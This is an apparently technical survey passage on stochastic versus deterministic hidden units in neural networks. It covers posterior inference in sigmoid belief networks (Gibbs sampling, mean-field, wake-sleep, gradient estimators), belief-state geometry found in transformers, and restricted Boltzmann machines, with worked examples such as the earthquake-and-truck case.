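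Training requires inferring which hidden states could have produced the observed answer. The learning algorithm uses a form of importance sampling: it draws several hidden states in a forward pass, weights each by how probable it makes the observed $y$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Backpropagation then adjusts the network in proportion to these weights, so that states with larger weights produce $y$ more accurately and become more likely for this $x$. In the $\pm 1$ example, when the observed answer is $+1$, samples with $h = 1$ receive nearly all the weight. Twenty or thirty samples per update were enough for training, but accurate evaluation took about 500.

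They tested the hybrid on three artificial datasets with a one-dimensional input and output. The table gives the average log-density of the test data, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Mixture density network | Sigmoid belief network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Bishop's original example | 1.05 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.03 |
| B, many narrow modes | −1.58 ± 0.11 | −1.33 ± 0.10 | −0.98 ± 0.06 |
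| C, modes far apart | 2.03 ± 0.05 | 1.74 ± 0.08 | 2.21 ± 0.16 |

Tang and Salakhutdinov's hybrid network is clearly better than the mixture density network only on dataset B, where many modes are present at once. The two tie on A, and their error margins overlap on C, although the paper says that its networks "consistently outperform all other methods". Adding deterministic units to the sigmoid belief network helped on all three datasets.

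The larger test used the Toronto Face Database. Given the average of one person's pictures, the network had to predict the distribution of that person's expressions. Training used 1,385 images of 100 people, and the test used 344 images of 24 others. A hybrid with two mixed layers, each with 32 stochastic and 96 deterministic units, reached an average log-density of 1534 nats. With one mixed layer, it reached 1488. A mixture of factor analysers (a classical mixture of Gaussians) reached 1406, the mixture density network reached 1321, and a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine reached 1146.

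The lead of 213 nats over the mixture density network amounts to only about 0.09 nats for each of the 2,304 pixels. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, one reviewer considered the gain over the factor analysers marginal for a much slower method (113 seconds of training against 10), and another noted that the datasets were small. The hybrid's hidden features also helped a separate network recognise expressions, raising accuracy from 33.2% to 39.2% when a block covered three quarters of the image, but only from 83.2% to 83.8% on clean images.

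### When a deterministic network does better

One reviewer wondered why the deterministic units wouldn't take over. In *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, Raiko, Berglund and colleagues (2014) ran a relevant comparison on the face task and a second task, in which the network predicts the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Lower scores are better in both columns.

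| Hidden units | Digits, negative log-likelihood | Faces, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All deterministic | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| All stochastic, Tang and Salakhutdinov's training method | 64.0 | 51.4 |
| All stochastic, a new approximate gradient | 53.8 | 26.3 |
| Hybrid, stochastic units trained | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| Deterministic, plus random units that stay at 50/50 | 52.0 | 21.4 |

On faces, the deterministic network easily beat the stochastic network trained with Tang and Salakhutdinov's method, and it tied with the hybrid. But a different gradient estimate roughly halved the error of the fully stochastic network, so the poor result was mostly a failure of training rather than of what such a network can represent. (Raiko and colleagues picked the learning rate for the face task by its test error, so small differences there mean little.)

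The best network on both tasks had untrained random units that acted as fair coin flips, unconnected to the input, and its deterministic units learned to turn those flips into different outputs. Raiko and colleagues conclude that hybrids probably do well because a deterministic network with a few random units is easier to train than a fully random one. Tang and Salakhutdinov had instead emphasised that binary units provide only finitely many centres. Both explanations may be true, but only the first explains why untrained random units work better than trained ones.

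Raiko and colleagues also prove that when training uses a single sample per example, making a hidden unit random can't improve the objective. Suppose a binary $y$ is on half the time, and the model predicts that $y$ equals a hidden unit $h$ with probability 0.9. With one sample, the objective is the average of $\log p(y \mid h)$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.1 = -1.20$ nats whether $h$ is random or fixed. With many samples, the objective is the logarithm of the average probability, and a random $h$ raises it to $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. In general, the one-sample objective is an average over the unit's two states, so it can't exceed its value with the unit fixed in the better state. In the digit experiment, using 20 samples instead of 1 improved the new estimator's score from 59.8 to 53.8.

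Stochastic training is sometimes unnecessary. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Simplified Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, trained ordinary sigmoid networks and then made the first hidden layer random at test time, keeping the same weights. On an artificial one-to-many problem, the negative log-likelihood fell from 5.29 to 1.56 with two hidden layers and from 4.85 to 0.39 with four. Part of this gain probably comes from having any extra spread in the predictions. The output's standard deviation was fixed at 0.05, so a prediction that was off by 0.2 added 8 nats to the deterministic network's negative log-likelihood for that example.

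On handwritten digit classification, where each image has one correct label, the same change barely raised the error, from 1.54% to 1.56%. With ReLU units, however, it raised the error from 1.49% to 5.73%.

### What is possible in principle

The untrained coins work because, under mild conditions, one can write any conditional distribution as $y = f(x, \eta)$, where $f$ is a deterministic function and $\eta$ is random noise that doesn't depend on $x$. A deterministic network that receives $\eta$ as an extra input only has to learn $f$. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that a sufficiently wide network with $n$ random inputs can approximate essentially any continuous distribution of an $n$-dimensional output.

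The theorem doesn't quite cover the $\pm 1$ example, because $f$ would have to jump from $-1$ to $1$. A steep continuous function comes close. If $\eta$ is a standard Gaussian and the output is $\tanh(100\eta)$, only about 1.2% of outputs fall between $-0.9$ and $0.9$.

The location of randomness in a network matters more than the amount. If only the last layer's weights are random, the output is a linear function of them, so Gaussian weights can produce only a Gaussian output. But a finite layer in which everything is random can destroy information about the input that later layers need. For classification, Sharma and colleagues note that it is enough to make a single random draw from the class probabilities that a deterministic network outputs.

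Networks made only of binary stochastic units can also represent any conditional distribution over binary outputs, but they may have to be huge. For $d$ inputs and $s$ outputs, Merkh and Montúfar (2019), in *Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove that one hidden layer of

$$2^d\,(2^{s-1}-1)$$

units is enough, which is twice the number Montúfar had given in 2015. Three inputs and three outputs need at most 24 hidden units, and ten of each need at most 523,264. Counting free parameters shows that ten of each need at least 49,883, so no cleverer construction can make the worst case small. The proof gives each possible input its own block of hidden units, which is close to storing a lookup table. Deep networks can get by with narrow layers, but then the number of layers grows exponentially.

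These theorems concern what a network can do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show that training will find that setting. Raiko and colleagues' results suggest that for binary units, finding it is the harder problem.

### Distributions encoded in deterministic activations

A deterministic network can also represent uncertainty about a hidden quantity by using a group of activations to encode its distribution. If the quantity has three possible states, three activations can hold their probabilities, which fully specify the distribution. Each probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 in that state and 0 in the others, so passing on only means loses nothing as long as there is a mean for every state.

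Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such distributions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small ones to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, meaning the posterior $b$ over the hidden states, and updates it after each symbol $z$:

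$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(z)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $z$ while moving from one state to another, and multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries. One of their examples repeats the cycle "0, 1, random bit". To an observer who doesn't know the phase, a first 1 is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and a random bit with probability 1/3. A second 1 in a row must be the random bit, so the next symbol is certainly 0.

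The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the 64 activations at the last layer to the three probabilities. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, and the fitted points clearly showed the fractal. Fitting on 20% of the data and testing on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

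A second process has distinct belief states that give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the belief states read from the network matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The transformer therefore kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. For this process, the belief state could be read only from all layers together. These processes had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the network used the belief states.

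In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a combination of five independent hidden processes. A distribution over all joint states takes 242 dimensions, whereas five separate distributions take 10. The trained network concentrated 95% of its activation variance in about 11 dimensions. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. Early in training, the networks still used about 10 dimensions, as if they used a factorised distribution, although this made their predictions worse. With heavier noise, they later expanded to more dimensions and recovered some of the lost prediction quality.

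The evidence now extends to large language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Without further training of the models, linear maps from their activations recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, whereas inserting random beliefs had no such effect.

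The high $R^2$ values call for some caution, because activations from sequences with only short-range structure also gave surprisingly high values for most of the processes. For some processes, the next-symbol probabilities alone determine the belief state, so fitting a linear map can't show which of the two the activations encode. The interventions are stronger evidence that the models use the encoded belief, although Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the models use the part of it that goes beyond the next symbol.

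The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. As an intermediate step, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a small transformer on generated text with a planted eight-state variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidate groups of features in the language model Gemma-2-9B, but calls the findings preliminary because features can fill a triangle-like shape without encoding a belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) looks for priors and posteriors about a user's preferences in fine-tuned models, and warns that reading them out can't show whether the model's predictions depend on them.

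### Which layer sets the limit

When all hidden units are deterministic, the distribution of $y$ given $x$ has the form that the output layer provides. A single Gaussian has one peak however many hidden units come before it, and separate sigmoid outputs are always independent given the input. These limits come from the output layer, so a mixture or a joint softmax removes them without random hidden units.

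Whether hidden units are random matters when many outputs have to reflect the same choice. Suppose the upper half of a digit fits a 3 and an 8 equally well. Deterministic activations can encode these two probabilities perfectly, but if the network then draws each pixel separately, it mixes pixels from both digits. In Raiko and colleagues' samples, the stochastic networks completed the same ambiguous upper half as different digits, which their deterministic network couldn't do. To form one consistent digit, the pixels have to depend on a shared random choice, which can come from a hidden unit, a noise input, a mixture component or a previously drawn pixel. Random hidden units are a compact option when there are many such choices to combine.

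## Inferring random hidden units: sampling and variational bounds

A shared random hidden unit can make many outputs agree, but it is harder to train than a deterministic one. The data show only the outputs, so a learning algorithm has to infer which hidden states could have produced them. In a sigmoid belief network, a single forward pass leads from known causes to possible effects. The reverse direction requires the posterior over the hidden states $h$ given the observed states $x$:

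$$p(h \mid x) = \frac{p(x,h)}{\sum_{h'} p(x,h')}.$$

The numerator is a product of forward probabilities and is easy to compute. The denominator has $2^n$ terms for $n$ hidden units.

A designer can sometimes avoid the reverse direction by choosing the order of the units. Neal's example is a medical network with symptoms first, hidden units in the middle and diseases last, so it can produce a diagnosis in one forward pass. Training it still requires inference, because patient records contain symptoms and diseases but not the states of the hidden units.

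### Explaining away

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate the difficulty with a house that jumps, for which the two possible causes are an earthquake and a truck. Each cause is a binary unit with a bias of $-10$, so each is on with probability 0.000045. The jump unit has a bias of $-20$ and a weight of $+20$ from each cause. With one cause on, its total input is 0, so it is on half the time. After a jump, the posterior over the four joint states of the causes is as follows.

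| Earthquake | Truck | Prior probability | Probability of a jump | Posterior after a jump | Factorised, same means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.9999 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |
| off | on | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |
| on | on | 0.000000002 | almost 1 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

The causes are independent before anyone observes the jump and almost perfectly anticorrelated afterwards. Given the jump, the probability of an earthquake is 0.5. If a witness then reports a truck, that probability falls to 0.00009, because the truck already accounts for the jump. This is called explaining away.

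The posterior means, (0.5, 0.5), don't capture this. A factorised distribution with the same means puts half of its probability on "both" and "neither", which are almost impossible. Weights of 20 are extreme, but any two independent causes that excite the same observed unit compete in this way to some degree.

### Gibbs sampling

Neal's method for sampling from the posterior is Gibbs sampling, a random walk through the hidden states:

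1. Fix the observed units at their known values and give the hidden units arbitrary states.
2. Visit one hidden unit and compute the probability that it is on, given the current states of all the other units.
3. Draw a new state for it with that probability.
4. Visit the other hidden units in turn, and repeat the whole sweep many times.
5. When the starting state no longer matters, collect states at widely spaced times as samples.

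The probability in step 2 is easiest to read as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(S_i=1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(S_i=0 \mid \text{rest})} = \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}s_j + \sum_{k>i}\log\frac{P(s_k \mid S_i=1,\ \text{rest})}{P(s_k \mid S_i=0,\ \text{rest})}.$$

The first sum is the unit's ordinary forward input, including its bias. The second measures how much turning unit $i$ on raises the probability of the current states of the units it feeds into. Updating unit $i$ therefore requires information from the units above it, the units below it and the other parents of the units below it.

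The walk can be very slow. Suppose it has reached "earthquake on, truck off" in the jump example. To reach the other explanation, it must pass through "both" or "neither", and each visit to a unit makes such a move with probability 0.00009. The walk therefore stays with one explanation for about 5,500 sweeps on average. A run of 1,000 sweeps would probably include only the earthquake explanation, and nothing in the samples would show that the truck explanation was missing. Neal acknowledges that it is hard to say how long a simulation must run. Simulated annealing, which starts from a flattened distribution and gradually sharpens it, can reduce this time.

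Given samples from the posterior, learning changes each weight $w_{ij}$ in proportion to the average of $s_j(s_i - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the forward probability that unit $i$ is on. In Neal's test, networks with six hidden units learned a distribution over nine binary attributes from 250 cases. After 200 sweeps, the sigmoid belief networks incorrectly predicted the last attribute from the others in 16% to 19% of the training cases, against 19% to 37% for Boltzmann machines. Neal kept a separate simulation running for every training case, which is practical for 250 cases. But Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, point out that storing all those hidden states makes such methods hard to scale to large datasets.

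### The variational bound

Variational methods replace the random walk with an optimisation. They choose a manageable distribution $q(h)$ and make it as close as possible to the posterior. Since $p(x,h) = p(x)\,p(h \mid x)$, the log-probability of the data equals $\log p(x,h) - \log p(h \mid x)$ for every $h$. Averaging over $q$, and then adding and subtracting $\log q(h)$, gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,h)] + H(q)}_{\text{variational bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid x)\big),$$

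where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. The KL divergence is never negative, so the first two terms are a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. The bound doesn't contain the posterior, so one can compute it without the intractable sum. For a fixed model, raising the bound also reduces the divergence by the same amount.

In the jump example, $\log p(x)$ is $-10.00$ nats. The table compares three choices of $q$.

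| Choice of $q$ | Expected log joint | Entropy | Bound | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cause on with probability 0.5, independently | −15.35 | 1.39 | −13.96 | 3.96 |
| Earthquake certain, no truck | −10.69 | 0 | −10.69 | 0.69 |
| Exact posterior | −10.69 | 0.69 | −10.00 | 0 |

The factorised distribution with the correct means has the worst bound. Ignoring one of the two explanations entirely gives a much better one.

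### Mean-field inference

Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan (1996), in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, restrict $q$ to factorised distributions. Every hidden unit has an adjustable mean $\mu_i$, and the algorithm fits a new set of means to each observed pattern.

Most of the bound is then a simple function of the means. The exception is the average of $\ln(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the weighted sum entering a unit. This term comes from the sigmoid, and its exact average runs over all joint states of the unit's parents. Saul and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that contains an extra adjustable number $\xi$ between 0 and 1:

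$$\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+e^{z})] \le \xi\,\mathbb{E}[z] + \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\xi z} + e^{(1-\xi)z}\big].$$

When the parents are independent, the average of an exponential of their weighted sum is a product with one factor per parent, so the right-hand side is easy to compute. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact average is 0.806. The bound gives 0.818 with the best $\xi$ and 0.974 with $\xi = 0$. This approximation adds a second gap to the KL gap, so the algorithm's bound is looser than the one in the table unless $z$ is certain.

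For each pattern, the algorithm alternates between tightening the bound with respect to every $\xi_i$ and updating the hidden means:

$$\mu_i = S\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\mu_j + \sum_k \big[w_{ki}(\mu_k - \xi_k) + K_{ki}\big]\Big).$$

The bias and the first sum are the same as in the mean-only forward pass. The second sum brings evidence back from the units that unit $i$ feeds into, and $K_{ki}$ accounts for those units' other parents. Mean-field inference therefore also passes means between units, but in both directions, and it repeats the updates until the means converge. Gradient ascent on the bound then adjusts the weights.

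The calculation uses each unit's variance $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, unlike a mean-only pass, because it averages exponentials over the unit's on and off states. It assumes that all correlations are zero, which can also make the variances wrong. In the jump example, the best factorised $q$ makes one cause almost certain and the other almost impossible, and the starting values and update order determine which. The true variance of each cause is 0.25, but mean-field inference gives nearly zero.

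Mean-field inference can miss explanations because it minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages $\log(q/p)$ over states drawn from $q$. This divergence is large if $q$ often produces states that are almost impossible under the posterior $p$, but omitting one of two equally probable explanations adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Confident mean-field probabilities can therefore mean that $q$ covers only one of several explanations that the data support.

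The experiments in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks* begin with 10,000 random three-layer networks with 2, 4 and 6 units from top to bottom, small enough for an exact calculation. With all six bottom units off, the bound on the log-likelihood differed from the exact value by 1.6% on average. Treating all bottom-layer patterns as equally likely gave a typical error of 22.6%. However, the weights were between $-1$ and 1, which favours a method that ignores strong interactions.

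The larger test used handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, reduced to binary images of 8 by 8 pixels. Saul and colleagues trained a separate network for each digit on 700 examples, using layers of 8, 24 and 64 units, and assigned each test image to the network with the highest bound. This method misclassified 184 of 4,000 images, or 4.6%. On the same data, the error rate was 4.8% for wake-sleep (described below), 5.6% for back-propagation and 6.7% for nearest-neighbour classification. The difference from wake-sleep is only about eight images, so the two methods performed almost equally well.

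Good classification doesn't show that the inferred posteriors were accurate. Raising the variational bound can increase the log-likelihood, but it can also lower the log-likelihood while narrowing the gap between the two. Saul and colleagues regard the second outcome as a form of regularisation that steers the network towards models with simpler posteriors. A network can therefore do well partly by learning hidden causes that rarely compete, which helps little if the real causes do compete.

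In general, computing likelihoods in belief networks is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. Saul and colleagues say that mean-field inference is bound to fail on networks with logical constraints or strong correlations between units.

### Using several mean-field solutions

If one factorised distribution can hold only one explanation, a weighted sum of them can hold several. In 1997, Bishop, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Approximating Posterior Distributions in Belief Networks using Mixtures*, proposed

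$$q(h) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, q_m(h),$$

where each $q_m$ is factorised. The bound for this mixture is the weighted average of the components' separate bounds plus the mutual information between $m$ and $h$, meaning how much a hidden state reveals about which component produced it. Two copies of the same component gain nothing. In the jump example, one component for the earthquake and one for the truck each have a bound of $-10.69$, and the mutual information is 0.69, so the mixture closes the gap almost completely.

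The mutual information is a sum over exponentially many hidden states, so Bishop and colleagues also bound it. On 5,000 random networks like those of Saul and colleagues, the average error fell from 1.57% with one component to 1.14% with five. They also trained small networks on images of horizontal or vertical bars, and the networks trained with more components tended to reach a higher true log-likelihood. A better bound alone would not have shown that the models had improved, because it could have come from a tighter approximation to the same model.

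Mixtures don't scale well to many separate ambiguities. With $M$ components, the mutual information can't exceed $\ln M$. Ten independent choices like the one between earthquake and truck leave a gap of $10\ln 2$, so closing it takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ components.

### Recognition networks and wake-sleep

Gibbs sampling and mean-field inference both require a new iterative calculation for each observation. The Helmholtz machine, introduced in 1995, replaces this calculation with a recognition network, which it adds to the generative network that runs from hidden causes down to data. The recognition network runs from the data up through the hidden layers and outputs a factorised distribution for each hidden layer given the states in the layer below. A single upward pass gives a sample from an approximate posterior.

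The wake-sleep algorithm trains the two networks in alternation. In the wake phase, the recognition network draws hidden states for a real observation, and the algorithm adjusts the generative weights to make those states and the observation more probable. The update is the same $s_j(s_i-p_i)$ rule that Neal used, with the recognition network's samples in place of Gibbs samples. In the sleep phase, the generative network draws hidden states and generates an artificial observation from them. The hidden states behind this observation are known, so the algorithm can train the recognition network to predict them from the observation, as in ordinary supervised learning.

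The main weakness, as Mnih and Gregor point out, is that the sleep phase doesn't raise the same bound as the wake phase, so the algorithm as a whole has no well-defined objective and may not converge. The sleep phase instead reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which heavily penalises $q$ for missing an explanation. In the jump example, half of the artificial jumps come from earthquakes and half from trucks, so a factorised recognition network learns to output 0.5 for each.

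This is the mode-averaging fault. In the next wake phase, a quarter of the samples for a real jump have neither cause on, and another quarter have both on. For the samples with neither cause on, the learning rule strongly increases the bias of the jump unit, as though houses often jumped for no reason. Mean-field inference would have settled on one of the two good explanations instead of averaging them into a bad one.

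Artificial data can also differ from real data. In the jump example, only about one sleep sample in 22,000 contains a jump, so the recognition network is rarely trained to infer the cause of one. Hinton and colleagues later changed the sleep phase to start from hidden states inferred from real data, which reduces both problems. They also used "complementary priors", which cancel the correlations caused by explaining away.

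### Score-function gradients

A recognition network could avoid the mismatch by learning from the variational bound directly. The obstacle is again that backpropagation can't differentiate through a discrete draw. The score-function estimator (called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning) differentiates the probability of the draw instead. If $\phi$ stands for the recognition network's parameters, the gradient of the bound is

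$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(h)\,\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(h \mid x)\big], \qquad f(h) = \log p(x,h) - \log q_\phi(h \mid x).$$

We can estimate it by drawing a hidden state, computing $f$, and changing $\phi$ to make that state more or less probable in proportion to $f$. The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy.

For example, a sigmoid unit might be on with probability 0.5, with $f$ equal to $-100$ when it is on and $-101$ when it is off. The derivative of $\log q$ with respect to the unit's weighted sum is $h - 0.5$, so one draw gives a gradient estimate of $-50$ if the unit is on and $+50.5$ if it is off. The true gradient is 0.25. Averaging about 40,000 draws would reduce the typical error to the size of the true gradient.

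Subtracting a constant baseline from $f$ leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged because $\nabla_\phi \log q$ averages to zero. With a baseline of $-100.5$, both draws give 0.25. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) derive the baseline that minimizes the estimate's variance. It is an average of the loss, weighted by $(h-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the unit is on. This baseline removes all the noise in the one-unit example, but in a real network $f$ also depends on hundreds of other random units, and the noise from those units remains.

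Mnih and Gregor made the method practical by subtracting two baselines, a running average and a prediction that a small neural network makes from the input, and dividing the result by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Without any of these three techniques, training barely progressed. The table shows their results on binary images of handwritten digits, as estimated upper bounds on the negative log-likelihood in nats per image, so lower is better.

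| Hidden units per layer | Wake-sleep | Score-function, factorised layers | Score-function, connected units within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120.8 | 113.1 | 103.8 |
| 500 | 121.4 | 112.8 | 104.4 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 102.2 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| 200, 200, 500 | 102.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 |

In the last column, the recognition network draws the units of a layer one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. It could handle the jump by first switching on the earthquake with probability 0.5 and then switching on the truck only if the earthquake is off. Allowing such correlations improved the result by 8 to 9 nats with one hidden layer but by only 1 to 2 nats with three. These numbers don't show how much of the gain comes from a better model and how much from a tighter bound.

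A restricted Boltzmann machine, an undirected model with one layer of random hidden units, has the best score in Mnih and Gregor's comparison, 86.3, but takes considerably more computation to train. NADE, an autoregressive model with deterministic hidden units, reached 88.9 and also beat every network in the table. On a collection of Reuters news articles, however, a model with 50 random hidden units and connections between them had a perplexity of 724 per word, against 742 for NADE's document version. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty.) With 200 hidden units, the first model's perplexity fell to 598.

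### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through estimator, which Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture, accepts a wrong gradient in exchange for less noise. The forward pass draws a 0 or a 1. The backward pass then treats the draw as if the unit had simply passed on its weighted sum, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output serves as the derivative with respect to the weighted sum. Schlesinger's algorithm for random sigmoid networks makes a similar compromise. (For continuous random variables, the reparameterisation trick offers low-noise gradients without this bias.)

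Bengio and colleagues compared the estimators in a digit classifier where 2,000 random units switched parts of the network on and off, with about 10% on at a time. The test error was 1.39% with straight-through gradients and 1.89% with the unbiased estimator, which needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switching part. An ordinary ReLU version had 1.60% error. Straight-through gradients can therefore train a good classifier, but these results provide little evidence about posteriors because fixed thresholds replaced the random draws during testing.

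A small example shows the effect of this bias. Let the loss be $(h-0.4)^2$ for a binary unit $h$ that is on with probability $p$. The loss is 0.16 when the unit is off and 0.36 when it is on, so the best random unit is always off. The straight-through gradient is $2(h-0.4)$, which averages $2(p-0.4)$, so training pushes $p$ towards 0.4, where the expected loss is 0.24. At $p = 0.1$ the average gradient has the wrong sign, although Bengio and colleagues say that the sign is right for a single layer. A deterministic unit that passes on its mean would also settle at 0.4, with a loss of zero. In this case, straight-through training gives the random unit the best setting for a mean-only network, even though the random unit can only output 0 or 1.

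## Deep belief networks and deep Boltzmann machines

Explaining away complicates the posterior, so Gibbs sampling, mean-field inference and recognition networks only approximate it. The posterior of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) factorises, so inference is exact and takes one step. Deep belief networks (DBNs) and deep Boltzmann machines stack RBMs to add layers, but both lose part of this advantage.

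### Restricted Boltzmann machines

An RBM has a layer of visible units $v$, such as pixels, and a layer of hidden units $h$. Every visible unit has a symmetric connection to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. The model gives each joint state an energy and a probability:

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij}, \qquad p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}.$$

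States with low energy are probable. The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all joint states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Switching on hidden unit $j$ lowers the energy by $b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, whatever the states of the other hidden units. Given the visible units, the hidden units are therefore independent, and the same holds in the other direction:

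$$p(h_j = 1 \mid v) = S\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big), \qquad p(v_i = 1 \mid h) = S\Big(a_i + \sum_j w_{ij} h_j\Big).$$

The first formula is an ordinary sigmoid layer. In an RBM, its activations are the exact posterior means of the hidden units. These means specify the posterior completely because it is factorised and binary.

### Contrastive divergence

The gradient of the log-probability of the data with respect to a weight is a difference between two averages:

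$$\frac{\partial \log p(v)}{\partial w_{ij}} = \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The first average is how often the two units are on together when the visible units are set to training data, and it is easy to estimate. The second is how often they are on together when the model runs freely. Estimating it properly requires resampling the two layers in alternation for a very long time.

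Contrastive divergence cuts this short. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the following recipe for the one-step version, CD-1:

1. Set the visible units to a training image and compute the probability of each hidden unit.
2. Draw a 0 or a 1 for each hidden unit.
3. From these states, compute the probability of each visible unit. This is the reconstruction.
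4. Compute the hidden probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
5. Change each weight in proportion to the product of its two units' values in step 1 minus the product in steps 3 and 4.

CD-$n$ goes back and forth $n$ times before taking the second measurement.

The smallest possible RBM has one visible unit and one hidden unit. With a weight of 1, no biases, and training data in which the visible unit is always on, the exact gradient is 0.256. The CD-1 update is 0.238 if the draw in step 2 gives a 1 and 0.420 if it gives a 0. The average update is 0.287, which has the right sign but is 12% too large. In larger models, the CD update isn't the gradient of any function, according to a result by Sutskever and Tieleman that Hinton cites.

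Sampling matters most in step 2 because it limits each hidden unit to sending at most one bit to the reconstruction, whereas passing on a probability would let it send a real number. Hinton calls this limit a strong regulariser and says it is very important to keep it. Probabilities can be used in the other steps. Nothing depends on the state drawn in the last hidden update, so sampling there only adds noise. Using probabilities for the reconstructed pixels speeds up learning, though there is some evidence that it gives slightly worse models of the data. Even a random network can therefore be trained largely with means, with one layer of sampled states between the data and the reconstruction.

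### An infinite network with tied weights

To generate an image from an RBM, one starts with a random state and resamples the hidden and visible layers in turn until the starting state no longer affects the result. Hinton and colleagues noticed that this is the same process as generating from a sigmoid belief network with infinitely many layers above the image. Each resampling step corresponds to one layer of this directed network, and all the layers share the same weights.

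The equivalence is surprising because inference in a sigmoid belief network is normally hard. Inference is easy here because of the prior that the higher layers define over the states of the first hidden layer. Hinton and colleagues call a prior complementary if its correlations exactly cancel those that explaining away would create, so that the posterior factorises. Tying the weights produces a complementary prior at every layer.

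For example, in an RBM version of the jumping-house model, the jump unit keeps its bias of $-20$ and its weights of $+20$ from the earthquake and the truck, but each cause now has a bias of $-20$.

| Earthquake | Truck | Prior in the RBM | Probability of a jump | Posterior after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | almost 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 0.000000004 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| off | on | 0.000000004 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
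| on | on | 0.000000002 | almost 1 | 0.25 |

The posterior now factorises exactly, with each cause on half the time. But under the new prior, earthquakes and trucks coincide about 50 million times more often than if they were independent. An RBM makes inference easy by assuming a different prior over causes, which may or may not fit the data.

The infinite network also explains what contrastive divergence leaves out. Each layer contributes to the gradient of the shared weights:

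$$\langle h^0(v^0 - v^1)\rangle + \langle v^1(h^0 - h^1)\rangle + \langle h^1(v^1 - v^2)\rangle + \dots$$

All the products cancel except the first and the last, which leaves the RBM's learning rule. CD-1 keeps only the first two terms, which add up to $\langle v^0h^0\rangle - \langle v^1h^1\rangle$, and drops the terms from the layers above.

### Stacking RBMs

A single RBM uses the same weights for two jobs. They define how hidden states produce images, $p(v \mid h)$, and they also define the prior $p(h)$. Greedy stacking keeps the first and replaces the second:

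1. Train an RBM on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and use them to infer hidden states for every training image.
3. Train a second RBM with these hidden states as its data.
4. Repeat for as many layers as desired.

The second RBM has room to improve on the first one's prior because that prior is usually an imperfect fit to the mixture of posteriors over thousands of images. This mixture is not factorised, even though the posterior for each image is.

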